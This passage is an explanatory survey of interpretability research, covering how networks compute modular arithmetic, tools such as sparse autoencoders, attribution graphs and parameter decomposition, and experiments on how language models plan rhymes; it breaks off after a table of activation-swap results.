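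In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the algorithms are less diverse than they appear, because the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. In the networks, each neuron is active only for a certain set of possible answers, and combining neurons of different frequencies narrows these to one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $P$, and the researchers report this pattern in several kinds of network, with one to four layers.

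Their theory assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, which they checked across these networks. I find the unification plausible, but it leaves out the steps on which the Clock and the Pizza differ, so whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" is supposed to cover. We still need to know which of the two a network uses to predict whether it will fail on nearly opposite numbers after losing all but one of its circles.

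Experts can also disagree about how the same kind of network works, even when they know exactly what function it computes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation account from modular addition to other operations, including combining permutations (reorderings of a list). According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and reached a different conclusion about how they work.

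### Looking in the right coordinates

Modular multiplication shows how much the choice of mathematical analysis matters. Networks learn it as well as they learn addition, but for some time their workings looked much messier. When researchers broke the activations down into waves, as they had for addition, they found every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which put the numbers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, an order that suits addition but not multiplication.

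With $P=7$, a better order comes from the powers of 3. Starting from $3^0$, they leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, then repeat. If you label each remainder with its exponent, 5 has the label 5 and 4 has the label 4. To multiply 5 by 4, you add the labels to get 9, subtract 6 because the remainders repeat every six steps, and look up the remainder labeled 3, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 5 × 4 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6. When the researchers put the numbers in this order, a few clean frequencies appeared, and the network turned out to multiply by adding labels around a circle.

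A compact description had existed all along, and the difficulty was finding it (claim 3). An AI reader might do well here, because it could try many more coordinate systems than a person would think of. But somebody had to know that this labelling, which mathematicians call the discrete logarithm, was worth trying, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for verse. The coordinates for addition, by contrast, carry over to a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures.

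### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process, from trained network to working code, with a system called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a short vector, called the running state, after each item. MIPS works in four steps.

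1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task with 100 per cent accuracy. For 16 of the tasks, a state consisting of a single number was enough.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour, so MIPS changes to coordinates in which the state's components interact as little as possible, and rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers.
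3. It looks for discrete states. If the states that occur fall into tight clusters, or onto a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with bits or whole numbers. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. The network is now a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them into a Python loop.

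For the addition of two binary numbers, the network's states formed four clusters, enough to encode two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that led to the shortest program. One bit was the current digit of the answer, and the other was the carry, which is 1 when at least two of the three inputs (the two incoming digits and the previous carry) are 1. This is the addition method taught in school, which MIPS had not been given. The researchers then used a program-verification tool to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, but the proof doesn't cover the network the code came from.

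The simplification in step 2 makes the programs much easier to read. The program for adding the last five numbers in a list stored those numbers and added them up, but without the simplification it used constants such as 198, −11 and 483.

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 solved 30, including 11 that MIPS failed, and both failed 19. We can learn little about today's models from this comparison. The researchers also point out that the benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, because they had discarded every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn. The two systems also did different jobs, since GPT-4 was not given a network to work from.

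MIPS failed for two main reasons. In some tasks the clusters were too blurred, so the table contained a few wrong entries and no short formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters. MIPS extracted a program for keeping a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. Nanda's team had worked out by hand how a different type of network adds modulo 113, so the automatic method was far from replacing a skilled human analyst.

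### A transformer designed to be read

Transformers are harder for such methods because their features share neurons. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Weights to Code* by changing the transformer. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers instead of one shared vector. Each component appends its result as a new variable, so the results don't overlap.

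Each component is also limited in what it can compute. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. The feed-forward block consists of tiny networks that usually take two numbers from the list and return one. Early in training, the choices of which position to copy from and which numbers to read are soft, so that gradient descent can adjust them. They gradually harden until each head copies from a single position and each tiny network reads specific variables.

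To extract the algorithm, the software then tests simple rules for each attention head, such as "copy the number one place back" or "copy the largest of the last few numbers", against what the head does on sample inputs. For each tiny network, it collects inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them, a technique called symbolic regression. Finally, it works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its rule or formula until only the original inputs remain. This takes between a few minutes and several tens of minutes per network.

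One task is to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code contains unpromising lines with coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56, but when multiplied out it reduces to

$$y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$$

which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, their accuracy was 99 per cent for binary addition, 98 per cent for checking whether brackets balance, 67 per cent for binary division by 3 and 2 per cent for simulating a particle in a magnetic field. MIPS scored perfectly on 21 of the same 24 tasks, including binary addition. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can also handle continuous quantities, and it produced accurate formulas for five tasks of that kind, such as the height of a falling object. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules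 don't reduce to ordinary arithmetic, such as recognising palindromes.

A network can get a perfect score with a strange program. The network that computes a running total modulo 3 reads the previous total back from its own output, so each step only has to add two numbers between 0 and 2. The extracted formula does this with two fractions, one with the sum minus 2.53 as its denominator. Because that fraction changes sign between sums of 2 and 3, the formula gives values within 0.02 of the correct 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 for sums from 0 to 4. For a sum of 5, which never occurs, it gives about 1.3 instead of 2.

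The tiny network behind this formula adds weighted inputs and applies simple functions, such as setting negative values to zero. It never divides, but symbolic regression found a fraction that happens to match its outputs on the inputs that occur. The extracted program therefore passes variables between components as the original network does, but within each component it only matches the outputs. This leaves out little of the algorithm when the components are this small, but would leave out more if they were larger.

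### Do the same conditions hold for verse?

All these researchers knew the function they were looking for. Each modular addition problem has one right answer, and knowing the rule helped them choose which mathematics to try. Parts of verse-writing can also be checked. A pronouncing dictionary can confirm that "passed" rhymes with "last", syllables can be counted, and Euclid's proof is either correct or not. But no rule determines which of the many correct couplets a model should write, or explains why "the primes from first to last" is a better opening than a duller line that also scans. The model's own probabilities can serve as the target, since anyone with the weights can compute them exactly, but knowing them doesn't show what kind of formula to look for.

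Size is a more obvious difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has about 35,000 times as many weights as Nanda's network. The number of possible inputs grows even faster. Nanda's team could run their network on all 12,769 questions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token texts. Their network also did only one task, while a language model's mechanisms for arithmetic or rhyme share weights with everything else the model can do.

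Discrete states look promising for the couplet. A program for it would need to track which line it is on, how many of the ten syllables it has used, whether the next one takes a stress, and what sound the line must end on. Each has a small number of possible values. But a network may not store these values in neat clusters, and MIPS failed on some tasks that a programmer would solve with ordinary counters. Other influences on the choice of a word, such as how well it suits the tone, are matters of degree. The Discrete Transformer shows that algorithms using continuous quantities can be recovered, at least when each formula has only two inputs, but nobody knows how many inputs a formula for tone would need.

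GPT-4 and Claude clearly fail the condition that a network be designed or selected for extraction, because they were built to perform well. MIPS searches for the smallest network that can do the task, and the Discrete Transformer forbids components to share space. One could try to train a model with the Discrete Transformer's design to write poetry, but Zhang and colleagues warn that tasks which draw on many positions at once may need more layers as the text gets longer, and they have tried only small networks. Even if this worked, the design would influence what the model learned. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tiny networks from a model that finds the larger of two numbers, it stopped computing the answer by arithmetic and used attention to pick out the larger number directly. A model designed to be readable could likewise learn to write good couplets by a method that Claude doesn't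 use.

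## Methods for taking a language model apart

A researcher has to start from the trained network, because nobody designed Claude to make its algorithms easy to extract. If the researcher runs Claude on a line of verse and stops halfway through the layers, there is a long vector of numbers at each position. The easiest thing to find out about such a vector is which words it makes the model more likely to output.

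### Reading words off an activation

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. If you nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state there and at later positions. For a small nudge the effect is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The researchers compute this matrix on a thousand prompts and take the average:

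$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and scoring every token with the model's last step. This produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects the activation has in only one context.

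Their main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending influences the words that lead up to it.

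These word directions make up what the researchers call the J-space. About 25 are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations but have a disproportionate effect. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers split the representation of that step into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept produced the answer matching the new concept 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when they also held the relevant J-space directions fixed.

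However, the lens misses a lot of what the model does. Claude can continue a passage with a fixed line width and break the lines in about the right place, so it must keep some count of the characters. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this, and swapping the directions that represent numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties doesn't move the line break. If someone asks Claude how long the line is, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes its answer from 46 to 65. Metre may work like the line breaks, in which case Claude could keep to ten syllables without "ten" or "syllable" appearing in the lens.

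The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to write. Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its sonnets became much worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. According to Anthropic's summary, fluent speech, simple facts and correct grammar don't depend on the J-space. Someone who used only the lens would therefore miss much of the computation needed to write a couplet.

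The lens also has no entry for a concept without a one-token name, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Nor have Gurnee and colleagues worked out how a word gets into the J-space. We can see that "fight" is active, but not how Claude found a word that rhymes with "night". (Other methods have an AI system describe an activation in whole sentences, at a higher cost and with more risk of invented detail.)

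### Sparse autoencoders

To account for the other 90 per cent or so of the activations, a reader needs features that nobody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It takes in an activation $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature, then multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results:

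$$f=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$, and the directions, which all have length 1, to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

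The pentagon from the toy networks shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose one of its five features is present at strength 1. The resulting activation is that feature's direction, but you can also get it by adding the two neighbouring directions at strength 1.62 each. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the error term is zero for both. The penalty is lower for the correct description, because its strengths add up to 1 rather than 3.24.

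The penalty also makes the estimated strength of a feature too low. If the true strength is 1 and the estimate is $f$, the squared error plus the penalty is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the estimate is 0.9.

The result is a dictionary of unlabeled features. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. The features also depend on the dictionary's size, since a larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones.

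Features never fully reconstruct a model's activations, and the missing part affects its predictions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite a test in which researchers replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training.

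An even bigger limitation for our purposes is that a sparse autoencoder shows which features are present but not how the network computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that each feature is typically a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own threshold-like response. Tracing how one feature affects another through a feed-forward block therefore either involves too many neurons to manage or gives an answer that fails to separate what holds in general from what holds only for one input.

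### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is an alternative to a sparse autoencoder that imitates the computation of a feed-forward block. Its structure is similar, but it takes the vector entering the block and learns to predict what the block will add to the residual stream. Each of its features has a pattern it detects and a vector it writes. To find how strongly one feature feeds a later one at the same position, you multiply the vector the earlier one writes by the pattern the later one detects. This calculation doesn't involve the thousands of neurons between them.

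In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Leaving out constants, the predicted output at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l}=\sum_{k\le l}D^{k\to l}f^{k}$$

where $f^k$ contains the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$ and $D^{k\to l}$ contains the vectors that they write to layer $l$. A piece of information that persists through ten layers then needs only one feature, where separate transcoders might need ten near-copies. The researchers traced simple behaviours this way in an 18-layer language model.

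The tracing starts with one run of the original model on one prompt. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from what a feed-forward block added, the researchers add the difference back as a constant, called an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from that run, as the blog summary *Paper of the Day* explains. This makes every effect of one feature on another linear. For example (with made-up numbers), if a feature for "rhymes with night" has strength 2 and its link to the output "fight" is 0.5, it adds 1 to the score for "fight".

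The result is an attribution graph. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds one by computing the direct effect of every input token, active feature and error term on each of the other features and on the scores for possible next tokens. A user can set a feature to a different value in the model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic's evidence that Claude plans its rhymes came from such graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind describe replications and extensions of this work on the website Neuronpedia.

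Error terms guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. If most of the influence on "fight" comes from error terms, the graph can't trace that influence any further back. Because attention is frozen, a graph can also show that information about "night" reached the end of the next line, but not why a head attended to "night".

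A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps. Suppose a network uses A to compute B in one layer and B to compute C in a later one. The feature for A can write directly to the later layer, so the transcoder can produce C without a feature for B, and the penalty on active features favors this. The graph would then show one step where the model takes two. Interventions on the original model can reveal the missing step, but only if someone suspects that B exists.

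Finally, each graph explains a single prompt. If you change "night" to "last", you have to recompute the features, the attention patterns and the error terms.

### Python programs for attention heads

Attribution graphs leave open what determines which tokens an attention head attends to. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, published in June 2026, addresses this question by using a language model to write code that predicts each head's attention.

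The researchers run the model they want to explain on short, simple stories and record the attention from each token to every other token. They select the strongest 2.5 per cent of these values and give Claude Sonnet 4 a summary in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The appendix also names GPT-4o. They ask for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention. The function may use standard language software, for example to find parts of speech. The researchers then pick out some sentences on which the function did well and some on which it did badly, show Claude the real and predicted attention, and ask for one revision.

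They rank the candidates by how much the predicted table $\hat{A}$ overlaps with the real table $A$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A})=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a token gives 80 per cent of its attention to one word and 20 per cent to another, and the program predicts 100 per cent and 0, the score is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67 per cent. Each token's attention adds up to 100 per cent in both tables, so a score of 79 per cent means the program puts about 88 per cent of the attention in the right place.

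The models were GPT-2-small (144 attention heads), BERT-base (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672). Writing and revising fewer than 4,000 candidate programs cost about $150, and the final library had one program for each of the 1,664 heads. BERT, which reads text in both directions, was the hardest to predict. The best program in the library scored an average of 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama, although the appendix gives 61 for GPT-2 and 67 for TinyLlama.

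The best program for a head was almost always one written for a different head. In TinyLlama this happened 99.9 per cent of the time, and choosing from the whole library raised the average score from 28 to 67 per cent. So Claude seldom worked out what a head does from that head's own data. Most of the success came from generating many candidate programs and scoring them.

The researchers then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in the three models that read from left to right, average perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by over 1,000 per cent after replacing just 5 to 10 per cent of the heads. On six multiple-choice tests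 of science and common sense, the models did about as well as before with up to 30 or 40 per cent of their heads replaced.

The paper's conclusion that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do seems too strong. Deleting the same heads instead gave nearly identical test scores until about half of them were removed in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the easiest heads to predict just attend to the first token, and removing them barely affects the models. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which could hide a small decline. Perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama is better evidence, because replacing heads with programs raised it less than deleting them did at every level the researchers tried.

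Even a program with a perfect score would leave out two parts of the computation. It replaces only the choice of where the head attends, while the original weights still determine what information the head brings back. It also takes the sentence as its input, whereas the real head takes activations that earlier layers computed. For example, a program might correctly predict that a head attends from the end of one line of verse to the end of the previous line, but we still wouldn't know how the network recognises the end of a line, or what the head carries over about the sound of "last".

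### Splitting the weights

Transcoders and Python programs imitate parts of a network with something of a different kind, so it's hard to relate them to the weights that do the work. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece of the matrix measures how well the incoming vector matches one pattern $v_c$ and outputs the vector $u_c$ in proportion to the match. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

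A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. The method, called VPD, trains the pieces so that they add up to the original weights but only a few are needed on any given input. A second network predicts how necessary each piece is at each position. If its predictions are right, weakening or removing any combination of the unneeded pieces should not change the output.

The phrase "in any combination" covers cases where two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, which would make them look unnecessary in a simple test, but removing either one alone changes the output. VPD is meant to count both as necessary. Nobody could try every combination, so the training uses some random ones and some that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible.

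Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these had any effect, and on average 205 were needed at each position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

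| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column looks worse than the losses do because models improve slowly late in training. These figures are respectable compared with the 10 per cent for GPT-4, where the dictionary replaced only one layer, but the two models differ so much in size that the comparison is rough. The stricter goal has not been met. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the output had changed noticeably, and after 160 steps it bore no resemblance to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks wouldn't be desirable anyway, so it is unclear how much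 resistance is enough.

VPD can also take attention apart, unlike transcoders for feed-forward blocks. Its pieces usually span several heads, which suggests that the head is often the wrong unit to study. One pair of pieces, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used what they had learned to hand-edit the weights the model uses to predict words for emotions, and its behaviour changed as they expected.

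The method doesn't give a readable rule for when each piece is needed. The second network determines that, and its published dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its main layers, six times as many as in the whole model it helps to explain. A reader still has to work out the rules and how the pieces combine in non-linear steps.

### Training with sparse weights

The alternative is to train a language model that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. The program gradually keeps fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand remains. Each neuron then has so few connections that the network has little room to spread a concept over many neurons.

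The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model had to choose between two continuations, and for each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well. They fixed each part of the model outside the circuit at that part's average activation. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

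One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the network, one neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, while another is positive for double and negative for single. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the network in total, so they also do other things.

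Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another, and so whether it needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Over ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no new opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit misclassifies it as flat.

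Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation is unusually well supported because it correctly predicted an error on inputs that nobody had used to develop it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

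Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day to understand, even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

A sparse model might still help to explain an existing one. The researchers pair it with an ordinary model, using "bridges" at each layer to translate activations between them. They run hybrids that do part of the computation in each model, and train the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids give nearly the same output as the ordinary model. A reader could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to test it in the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and the bridges themselves could perform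 some of the computation that the reader attributes to the circuit.

### From parts to a program

Joining the attribution graphs for a thousand couplets would not make a program that writes the next couplet, because each graph treats its attention patterns as given. Such a program would need rules for computing those patterns from the text and for determining which features become active on a prompt that nobody has traced.

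One could try to build the program from the links between transcoder features, since the links' weights don't change from prompt to prompt. But superposition makes many of those links accidental. In the pentagon, for example, each feature registers weakly on its neighbours even if they are unrelated. This causes little trouble on a single prompt, because few features are active. But a program that covers every prompt has to include all the features, and somebody has to decide which links between them are part of the algorithm.

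VPD's requirement about combinations also helps here. Suppose one explanation needs pieces 1 and 2 for a line about soldiers, and another needs pieces 3 and 4 for a line about primes. A program for both lines has to contain all four. If pieces 3 and 4 don't affect the model's output on the soldiers line, whether they are present, absent or weakened, the two explanations can be combined safely. If the researchers had tested only removing all the unneeded pieces at once, adding pieces 3 and 4 back might change that output.

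Another approach starts with a complete program and cuts it down. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* translates a small transformer into code, then uses interventions to find a small part of the code that is enough to perform the task. This often produced a simple program for networks that had learned a task well enough to handle longer inputs than they were trained on. But these networks were small and had learned only algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

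Of the language-model circuits described here, the one that closes quotations is closest to a finished program. It specifies where to look, what to copy and which mark to produce, and the same steps work whatever the quoted text contains. A comparable program for the couplet would have to specify how the model finds the sound of "last", how it chooses among words with that sound, and how that choice affects each earlier word in the line.

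## How language models plan a rhyme

Rhyme is a good test of how a model chooses its words. The model has to end the second line of a couplet with the sound that ended the first, often about eight tokens earlier. The words just before the rhyme don't determine that sound, so the model must get it from the first line.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could write a rhyming line. It could plan, picking a candidate for the last word first and writing towards it, or improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. A model that improvises may find that no rhyming word fits the line it has written. For example, if the first line ends in "last" and the second begins "Their product, plus one, has a prime off the", the natural next word is "list", which doesn't rhyme.

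*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits planning into two parts that an experiment can test separately. In forward planning, something inside the model represents a particular word or concept and causes the model to output it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and that representation might cause it to output "Austin" two tokens later. This would not be backward planning, because the model would have written "is" before the answer whatever the capital was.

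A model could also do something between planning a word and improvising one, by carrying the sound of "last" into the second line without having chosen a word with that sound. Some of the experiments below test for a chosen word and others only for a sound, which partly explains why their results disagree.

### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

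The researchers traced the word "rabbit" backwards with an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another on a single prompt. They expected to find rhyme and meaning coming together at the end of the second line. Instead, an important part of the graph was at the line break, before Claude had written any of that line. The graph shows three steps:

1. Features at the word "it" activate features for endings that sound like "eet", "it" or "et".
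2. At the line break, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Other features there promote words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".
3. The candidate features then feed into features at the end of the second line that make the model say "rabbit".

To check the graph, the researchers changed the features in Claude itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" that they had found in another poem, and the probabilities for the last word changed. They repeated this at one token after another, and it had an effect only at the line break.

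They also looked at the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". So "rabbit" influenced "like", which comes three words earlier, and this could not have happened if Claude had been improvising. Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude switch to wording that suits "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

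Lindsey and colleagues tested this more widely on a random sample of 25 poems, injecting either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem's first line described a silver moon casting its gentle light. Without any injection, Claude's second line ended in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." With "rabbit" injected, the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, but Claude still built a sensible line around it. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests the feature carries some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

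The injections show that Claude can write towards a word that researchers have inserted. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence that it does this without intervention, because that feature was already active. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their 30-million-feature transcoder missed some plans, or Claude doesn't always plan. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample.

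Anthropic's later swap of "fight" for "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used a different tool, supports the same conclusion. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment because the model and the transcoder are private, so several groups have looked for the same behaviour in models whose weights anyone can download.

### Moving the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues used a much simpler method than a transcoder. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ee", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. For 85 of these lines, they recorded a model's activations at the end of the line and took the average. The difference between two families' averages gives a steering vector:

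$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}\big)$$

If one number in the activation averages 3 for lines ending in "-ight" and 1 for lines ending in "-ee", steering from "-ee" to "-ight" adds 3 to it, which is the difference of 2 multiplied by 1.5. The factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. The researchers added the vector at a single token of a new first line, let the model write the second line, and checked which rhyme family its last word belonged to. They tested the other 20 first lines in each family, and the model wrote 50 second lines for each one.

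The steering experiment covered 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. In nearly all of them, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. The exceptions were among the models that rhymed worst without steering. Something at the end of the first line therefore determines the rhyme in all these models, including the small ones.

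Steering worked at the last word of the first line in every model. It had a strong effect at the line break, where Anthropic had found its effect, only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (which have 9 and 27 billion weights). In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also blocked later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model still planned well when they blocked only one, but it could not rhyme properly when they blocked both, so it seems to keep usable information about the rhyme in both places.

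### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information researchers can read from a model's activations at the line break with the information the model uses there. To measure what can be read, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply an activation by a table of weights and add constants to give a probability for each possible word. They trained each probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which the model had yet to write, and tested it on another 200.

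In the largest models, probes did well at the line break, and far better there than at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap between the two positions grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary prose, however, when Ma and Rui trained probes to predict a token eight places ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

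To find out what the model uses to choose a rhyme, the researchers took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They copied the activations from one position in the "fear" version into the "fright" version. When this worked, the model produced endings such as "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". They used five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

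| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

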